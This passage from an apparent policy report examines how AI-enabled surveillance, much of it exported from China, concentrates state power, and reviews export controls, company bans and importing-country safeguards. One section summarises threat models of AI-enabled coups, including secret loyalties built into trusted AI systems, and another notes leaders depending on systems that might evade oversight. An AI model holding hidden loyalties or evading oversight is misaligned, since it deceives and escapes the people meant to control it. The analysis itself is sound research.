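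Weber also imagines an officer telling such a system, after a protest, to prevent another one. The system would identify everyone who took part, block them from public transport for two days and message their friends to warn them to stay away. Several parts of this scenario already exist. Xu reports, from an interview with a local official in Sichuan, that the Golden Shield alerts local police when a petitioner on a police blacklist books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, and the police send officers to stop the journey.

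AI companies' reports on misuse also provide evidence of what officials want. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with code and sales pitches for a tool that collected posts about protests in Western countries. The users claimed the tool sent reports to Chinese security services. In October 2025, OpenAI described a user who wanted help proposing a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. These cases are good evidence of demand, but they don't show that the systems worked or that anybody built the second one.

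A third case suggests that AI has not yet replaced many people. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had kept notes in ChatGPT on a campaign to intimidate critics abroad. The campaign appeared to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

AI is best at reading, sorting and choosing targets, but people still have to make the arrests. Chinese police robots can patrol and report suspicious behaviour but may not arrest anyone, and Weber quotes a police maxim that they are "digital assistants, not digital deciders". A ruler with today's technology could probably manage with far fewer analysts, somewhat fewer informers, and about as many people to make arrests and control crowds.

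### Watching the officials

A ruler can use the same tools on the government's own staff. China's leaders have long relied on reports from local officials, who play down riots and exaggerate successes. Weber argues that cameras and AI let the leadership bypass these officials. Two regional systems, one around Beijing and one around Shanghai, already combine data on areas where about 283 million people live, a fifth of China's population.

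Whether the system shields officials from scrutiny depends largely on who controls it. The petitioners whom police stop on the way to Beijing are often trying to complain about local officials. The system protects those officials from their superiors when the local police run it, but could expose them when the central government does.

Secret files can also give the people who keep them power over the ruler. Pei argues that China's leaders maintain several rival security agencies so that no single agency controls what the leaders know. A single command centre that combines all the data would weaken this protection. The ruler would depend on fewer people, but each would be more dangerous to the ruler.

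Surveillance of elites helped keep a government in power in Peru even before modern AI. In the 1990s the intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, secretly filmed himself bribing politicians, judges and media owners. The videos gave him a hold over all of them and for years helped President Alberto Fujimori stay in power. In September 2000 somebody leaked one of the videos, which helped bring down the government, and Fujimori was out of office by the end of November.

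### Voters, courts and the press

Governments can use surveillance to punish political acts that leave a record, though it cannot easily reveal how someone voted in a secret ballot. In Venezuela, several million people signed a petition to remove President Hugo Chávez. The government put their names into a program called Maisanta and distributed it to officials. Xu cites research that found the signers' earnings then fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The government did this with a list and ordinary software. With AI, a government could also target people who never signed anything by inferring their politics from their messages and movements, though it would punish some of them by mistake.

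Surveillance endangers courts and legislatures partly by enabling blackmail of the kind Montesinos practised. A judge may also rule cautiously, even without being threatened, if the security service can read their messages. Researchers would find this very hard to detect, because a cautious ruling looks the same whatever the reason for it.

Courts can counter the effect of surveillance technology. Dragu and Lupu point out that technology makes it easier for a government to prevent opposition, while legal limits make it harder. If judges throw out illegal evidence or punish officers, the government does less prevention and the opposition organises more. This protection depends on judges whom the government cannot intimidate.

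Journalists and civil society groups depend on people willing to talk to them. If an official's phone records show a call to a reporter, the government can find the source without acting against the reporter. Ugandan and Zimbabwean activists have already described withdrawing from groups and phone conversations for similar reasons.

Bencherif, citing the Institute of Development Studies, claims that cameras in Africa cluster where opposition parties organise and where protests have happened. This pattern, if real, is worrying, but it could also arise because city centres have a lot of protests, traffic and crime. To show political targeting, researchers would need to compare camera numbers in opposition areas with those in equally busy areas with similar crime rates.

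### Whether the capability can be bought

Weber disputes two reasons sceptics give for why other governments cannot copy China's system: that it costs too much, and that it depends on informers and a disciplined party that nobody can import. Even poor governments such as Uganda's and Zimbabwe's find the money, with help from free trials, subsidies and loans. Ecuador paid for some of its equipment with oil. Many autocracies also have plenty of their own staff. Iran's Basij militia alone had about one million members in 2022, in a country of 89 million.

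This is a good reply to the claim that exports don't matter, but it doesn't support the power-concentration argument. If imported systems work because Iran already has a million militia members, then the technology makes a large security force more effective without freeing the ruler from it. Governments with few reliable people have the most to gain from replacing people with technology, but they are also the least able to run it. Training from suppliers helps with this. The Chinese digital forensics company Meiya Pico has trained police in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Bangladesh, though Bangladesh's government still fell.

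Buying also creates a new dependence on the supplier, which can withhold repairs, updates or spare parts, and a foreign government can force it to do so. Weber notes that China's 2017 intelligence law obliges Chinese companies to cooperate with its intelligence services, and concludes that data they collect abroad will be available to the ruling party. The law shows that Beijing could demand that these companies hand over footage from an importing country. It doesn't show that Beijing has done so, but a ruler planning to defy China would have good reason to wonder whether it has.

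Governments depend less on suppliers for some kinds of AI. OpenAI could ban its users because they needed its servers, but the protest-monitoring tool itself apparently ran on a version of Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download. A government that runs such a model on its own computers needs nobody's permission, although it still needs chips and engineers.

### AI-enabled coups and permanent rule

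Forethought considers much stronger AI than a safe-city system contains: systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It identifies three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others trust, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and established democracies are also at risk.

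In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow...* (Wiblin, 2025), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson describes three routes to a takeover. Plotters could subvert an existing army through its AI systems, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The third route is closest to the cases of imported surveillance.

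The argument changes when a ruler buys AI from abroad. The ruler has no exclusive access to it, since the supplier can sell the same system to a neighbour or a rival. Any secret loyalty built into the system would most likely be to the supplier or its government, and the importing country may have nobody who can find it. Imported AI could therefore replace a ruler's dependence on soldiers with dependence on a foreign power.

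Another objection is that before machines can replace the army, people have to buy them, install them and let them take over. Generals can see the threat to their position, and they have the most reason to act while the ruler still needs them, so the attempt could cause the coup it is meant to prevent. The secret loyalties Forethought describes partly answer this objection, because generals who don't notice the change can't resist it.

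The most extreme version of the argument is that AI could make authoritarian rule permanent. Weber writes that regimes that rely on digital repression last longer than others. This is a correlation, and it may arise because rich, well-organised regimes both last longer and buy more technology. In Beraja and colleagues' data, one of 21 heavier importers democratised, compared with five of 23 lighter ones, but the difference could easily be chance. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* argues that the field still lacks a theory connecting governments' use of digital tools to their wider aims.

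Weber doubts that any amount of surveillance will make China's regime secure, because leaders will keep making bad decisions. Its strict Covid-19 lockdowns brought thousands of people onto the streets in November 2022, in what were probably the largest anti-government protests since 1989. Handing decisions to AI might avoid some human mistakes, but Weber warns that the leadership would then depend on systems that it does not fully understand and that might evade oversight.

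### Bad information

Surveillance can also make it harder for a ruler to know what people think. The more people fear punishment, the more carefully they hide their opinions, so a language model's summary of a million posts may reflect only what people consider safe to write. Xu argues that governments can reduce this problem by keeping repression quiet. But quiet repression frightens fewer people, so a ruler has to choose between deterring opponents and learning who they are.

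Even accurate data can mislead officials about what will happen next. In autumn 2024, students in Zhengzhou began cycling 65 kilometres overnight to the city of Kaifeng, many of them to eat dumplings. The authorities had weeks to watch them on cameras and drones but, according to Weber, were still shocked when tens of thousands joined in, and hurriedly shut the rides down. The students weren't hiding anything, but they did not know how many others would come.

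People also get used to being watched. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue from Chinese evidence that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they learn how rarely rule-breakers face consequences. A government can renew the fear by punishing more people, but it then needs police, prosecutors and jailers again.

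### Citizens' own use of AI

Civic groups in Africa also use AI to check facts, monitor hate speech and observe elections, but Bencherif thinks they are badly outmatched because governments and their suppliers have the data, computing power and contracts. In *Testing the Limits*, Sheives, Cooley and colleagues (2026) also see an imbalance between authoritarian powers and civic groups, but they note that new technology lets supporters of democracy go on the offensive.

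Better tools for the opposition may not make a government less secure. In Dragu and Lupu's example, if only the government's technology improves from 1 to 2, its chance of falling drops from 25 to 11 percent. If both sides' technology improves equally, the chance drops further, to 8 percent, because the government expects more trouble and puts much more effort into prevention. But when the government's technology is poor, better tools for the opposition do make the government more likely to fall.

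The model covers only attempts to organise against the government, and AI can help citizens in other ways. An election observer can use it to compare thousands of photographed polling-station results with the official count, without needing to gather a crowd. If the totals don't match, the observer can take the evidence to a court, a newspaper or an army officer who is deciding whether to obey.

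## Controls on the trade and on use

Outside governments have mostly tried to limit the harm from exported surveillance by restricting the companies that make the equipment. The best-known American measure controls what Chinese firms can buy from the United States, but it does not stop them from selling cameras to Uganda or Serbia.

### The US Entity List

Exporters need a US government licence to supply American goods, software or technology to the foreign organisations on the Entity List. In October 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 organisations over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in western China. They included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. drops Entity List hammer on Chinese facial recognition unicorns*. The department had added Huawei that May.

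Wang's *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist* reports that the US Commerce Department added five of the company's Xinjiang subsidiaries to the blacklist in March 2023 and confirmed that it could list companies on human rights grounds. Officials review licence applications involving these subsidiaries with a presumption of denial, according to Mondaq's *The Department of Commerce Enhances Focus on Human Rights*.

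The department had to name the subsidiaries because listing a company does not automatically cover the firms it owns. A September 2025 rule was meant to change this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the department's export control office, says the rule would extend the restrictions to any firm at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, counting their stakes together. If Hikvision owned 30 percent of a distributor and Dahua owned 25 percent, the rule would cover the distributor.

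After about six weeks, the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year. In November 2026, its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, an American company can generally sell to an unlisted subsidiary of Hikvision if the goods are not meant for the parent company.

There is little evidence on whether the listings have reduced sales to importing countries. *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022) concluded that supply chains were too opaque to show how well sanctions and export controls were working. Biometric Update's *Report finds US technology still flowing into China’s surveillance system* describes a report in which Democrats on a US House committee said that American chips, cloud computing and AI tools still reach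 Chinese surveillance firms. The Democrats had a political interest in criticising the administration's export policy, but the loophole for subsidiaries that they want to close does exist.

The Entity List did not stop Huawei from agreeing to repair Lahore's cameras in 2023, four years after the company was listed. In Uganda, according to Museveni, sanctions on Huawei led a local firm to take over maintenance of the cameras, which stayed in use.

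A better test would compare the foreign contracts that listed and unlisted Chinese firms won before and after 2019. The trade data from Beraja and colleagues end in 2021, so they cover only two full years after the listings, both during the pandemic.

Other American rules keep Chinese equipment out of the United States. In June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission widened a 2022 ban on new equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese manufacturers, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). In October it blocked a dashboard camera and a video transmitter because they contained chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, according to Smalley's *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (2026). Cities in other countries can still buy the same devices, and manufacturers that lose American customers have more reason to look for customers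 elsewhere.

### The American proposal on facial recognition

Governments can also control exports of a type of product, regardless of which of their companies makes it. After Western equipment was used to monitor Arab Spring protesters, France and Britain led negotiations to control exports of some intrusion software and network surveillance systems, according to CSIS's *Export Controls and Human Rights*. The resulting controls are part of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting states coordinate their lists of sensitive goods. These controls do not cover ordinary facial recognition.

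In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed adding facial recognition to the American export control list. The controls would have covered systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024). No final rule seems to have followed.

The bureau also proposed restricting exports to foreign security bodies and limiting the help that Americans can give them. In *US Commerce Department Steps Up To Protect Human Rights*, Freedom House's Brody (2024) welcomed the inclusion of police forces down to the municipal level, because earlier controls on buyers had mainly concerned armies. Brody wanted the product controls to cover recognition by voice, eyes and gait as well. Even with that addition, the product controls would probably have missed newer software that searches video for descriptions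 such as "man in a red shirt carrying a banner", because clothing is not a biometric feature.

### The European catch-all

The European Union adopted new export rules in 2021. Exporters always need a licence for products on the EU's control list, such as equipment for intercepting phone calls. Article 5 of the rules adds a "catch-all" for surveillance products that are not on the list. An exporter has to work through it roughly as follows:

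1. **Check the product.** The catch-all applies only if the product's main purpose is to watch people covertly, using data from information or telecommunication systems.
2. **Check the buyer.** The exporter must look into the intended use. Warning signs include past misuse of a similar product and a buyer's ties to an abusive government.
3. **Tell the authorities.** An exporter who knows that the buyer intends to use the product for repression or serious human rights violations must notify the national authority, which decides whether the sale needs a licence. The authority can also step in without waiting for the exporter.

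Safe-city systems do not fit these rules well. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) exclude cameras, even high-resolution ones, that film people in public spaces. Facial recognition software that analyses stored video could be covered, but only if its developers designed it for covert surveillance. The peace research institute SIPRI doubts that software using footage from visible street cameras could meet that test.

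The guidelines leave some room for a broader reading. Surveillance in public can count as covert if the authorities use the data for purposes people don't know about, and cameras combined with AI may qualify even though the cameras alone do not. A system that a government says is for catching robbers but uses to identify protesters could therefore count. However, the exporter must report the sale only if it has "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse. Knowing that misuse is possible is not enough, and a police force that plans to track protesters is unlikely to tell the supplier.

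SIPRI wrote in October 2024 that use of the catch-all had been "limited to date", probably in part because exporters did not understand how to apply it. Companies had asked for concrete examples, but the final guidelines included no case studies. The European Commission is supposed to evaluate the catch-all after September 2024, but the rules set no deadline.

Sanctions are a simpler tool for the worst cases. By 2024 the EU had used them to restrict exports of certain surveillance equipment to Belarus, Iran, Syria, Myanmar and Venezuela. Sanctions remove the need to guess what each buyer intends, but governments usually agree on them only after serious repression has begun.

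### A voluntary code

In March 2023 the United States and its partners released a code of conduct, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023) calls voluntary and nonbinding. The text, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) as *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*, commits members to keep their export controls up to date, share information about risks and seek assurances from buyers. It contains no penalties, and because members don't have to publish the sales they refuse, outsiders can't tell whether it has prevented any.

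The law firm Thompson Hine lists 24 members at the time of the release. China, Russia and Israel were not among them. Neither were Italy, whose company Hacking Team sold spyware to Ethiopia, and Sweden, home of the camera maker Axis. Ecuador did join. Its own emergency-response network runs on Chinese equipment, but the code covers only what members export, not what their police buy.

### Company bans

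According to Beraja and colleagues, Microsoft banned sales to police departments in 2018, IBM later banned sales to certain types of regime, and Google banned all sales to governments. The other 20 American companies in the trade data had announced no such policy.

Each of these bans leaves gaps. In Mauritius, a telephone company bought the safe-city system and leased it to the police, so a ban on sales to police departments might not have applied. A ban based on regime type does not help if a democracy buys the system and then becomes a dictatorship.

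China already sold relatively more surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies before 2018, so the bans do not explain that pattern. The evidence is imprecise, since leaving out the later deals removes more than half of the sample. It also concerns overall patterns, so a few buyers may still have switched to China because an American company refused them.

### Who would sell instead

A government that cannot buy from one company has many others to choose from. Peterson and Hoffman list Bosch in Germany, Axis in Sweden, Oosto in Israel, NtechLab in Russia, Hanwha in South Korea and NEC in Japan, as well as American and Chinese suppliers. Chinese firms don't seem to be confined to small or cheap projects. In the few deals with known prices, the median contract was worth $22.5 million for Chinese sellers and $21.5 million for sellers from other countries.

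Suppliers from democracies have also sold to repressive governments. Peterson and Hoffman write that Libya's security agents spied on journalists with technology from the French company Amesys, and that Bahrain probably used equipment from Germany's Trovicor to intercept activists' messages.

Refusing a sale can do some good even if another company steps in. Suppose a government has a fixed budget that would pay for 1,000 cameras from its preferred supplier. If that supplier refuses and the next one charges 25 percent more, the government can afford only 800. That modest reduction could leave whole districts without cameras.

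Refusing to supply a product does more when the replacement is much worse or does not exist. Basic camera chips are probably a poor target, because HiSilicon already makes chips with built-in face detection. Face detection only finds faces in an image, and training software to recognise whose faces they are takes far more computing power. The House Democrats therefore want to restrict Chinese firms' access to high-performance computing. Peterson and Hoffman consider American companies particularly important suppliers of the hardware behind surveillance systems, which gives the United States more influence over Chinese products than one would expect from its share of finished systems.

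Skilled help can be even harder to replace. Ugandan officers had spyware in 2018 but reportedly could not read Bobi Wine's messages until Huawei's technicians helped them. The proposed American limits on helping foreign security bodies address this kind of help but would not apply to Huawei's Chinese staff. Brody gives the example of former US government hackers whom the United Arab Emirates hired to spy on journalists and opposition figures.

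Countries without domestic investment in AI were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, according to Beraja and colleagues. If all foreign suppliers refused to sell, these governments would find it hardest to replace them, but China would have to join the refusal.

### Rules in the importing country

Importing countries can regulate all suppliers at once, because their laws apply to whichever system the police use.

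| Safeguard | What it requires | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Open tender | The government publishes what it needs and lets suppliers compete | Mauritius avoided one through a security exemption |
| Loan disclosure | The government publishes the terms before it signs | Mauritius kept its contracts confidential |
| Data-protection law | The police assess the risks and justify their use of personal data | It obstructed facial recognition in Serbia, but Mauritius's prime minister can set it aside |
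| Court authorisation | A judge approves a watchlist or search | Little direct evidence from importing countries |
| Independent audit | An outsider checks the equipment and the searches | Kenya's auditor found broken cameras, but only after the government had paid |
| Limit on retention | The police delete recordings after a fixed time | Little evidence from importing countries |

Publicity can at least delay a purchase. In 2013, public outcry made Zambia's government cancel its first safe-city contract. This delayed the project by three years, and the system was still unfinished when President Lungu lost the 2021 election.

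Approval requirements may also affect how the police use surveillance. Officers in one Chinese city told Chen and Zhan that they liked tracking phones partly because they needed only the city's approval. If easy approval makes a tool more attractive even in China, requiring a judge's approval could make officers elsewhere more selective. This assumes that the judge can refuse safely and that the software blocks unapproved searches.

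The audits in Kenya and Pakistan mainly checked whether the cameras worked. To detect political misuse, auditors would need the watchlists and a log of every search, including who ordered it and why. They would also have to check that officers could not delete entries.

Limits on how long police can keep footage matter most after a protest. Police who can identify 20 people a day from recordings would identify about 1,200 in two months. If they must delete the footage after two weeks, they can identify only about 280, unless they copy it first. A limit should therefore also cover copies, with exceptions only for named investigations.

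Vague security exemptions can undo many of these protections. Peterson and Hoffman note that authorities often do not define "public security", and that some laws on AI surveillance merely legalise systems already in use. In Argentina, public security needs have overridden people's ability to correct wrong data about themselves, despite data-protection laws. Independent courts may matter more than the law's wording. That would fit Carter and Carter's finding that internet shutdowns rose mainly in democracies with a weak rule of law.

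### Valenciennes and Naypyidaw

A law can restrict how a surveillance system is used after it arrives. In 2017 Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras capable of facial recognition. According to Peterson and Hoffman, the local authorities do not use all the cameras' features because French law bans real-time facial recognition. Rules on tenders and loans could easily have missed the cameras because they were a gift. Chinese companies have also offered free or discounted equipment in Latin America, so a country that regulates only its purchases leaves a gap.

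Legal protection can disappear with a change of government. Naypyidaw, the capital of Myanmar, has 335 Huawei cameras in a system that alerts the authorities to people on a wanted list. Huawei says it did not develop the recognition software. After the army took power in 2021, it removed protections against warrantless surveillance, searches and seizures. Without buying anything, the new rulers could use the existing cameras with fewer legal limits.

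### Whether to offer a safer system

Some governments want cameras because their cities have high crime, and they may buy from China if nobody else makes a reasonable offer. Peterson and Hoffman argue that democracies should provide an alternative, starting by showing that they can use these tools responsibly at home. They also want democracies to fund research on software that protects privacy and to propose technical standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Only Chinese companies had been proposing facial recognition standards there, and many countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East had adopted those standards.

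A safer system could delete recordings automatically, keep a log that officers cannot edit, and leave out live facial recognition. A lender could also fund police radios and emergency lines but not recognition software. This would meet some of the demand. The Institute of Development Studies found no compelling evidence that the African systems had reduced serious crime, so governments should test the cameras' benefits before paying for a whole network.

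Myanmar illustrates the main objection, which is that a later government can turn any system to repression. The strength of this objection depends on the country. If a country has a 2 percent chance of a hostile takeover each year, the chance of one during a system's 15-year life is about 26 percent. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, the 15-year chance is about 1.5 percent. A supplier might reasonably sell equipment to the lower-risk country and refuse to sell the same equipment to the higher-risk one, even if both have good laws and honest police today.

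Technical limits can slow a new government down, but some are easy to reverse. Installing cameras without recognition software gives only partial protection, because a government can add software to an existing network much faster than it can build a new one. Deleting recordings gives better protection, because a new government can't search recordings that no longer exist, although it can start collecting them again.

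A supplier could also make the software depend on a licence that the supplier can cancel after a coup. Many legitimate governments would refuse to give a foreign company the power to switch off part of their police system, especially if a competitor offered the same software without that condition.
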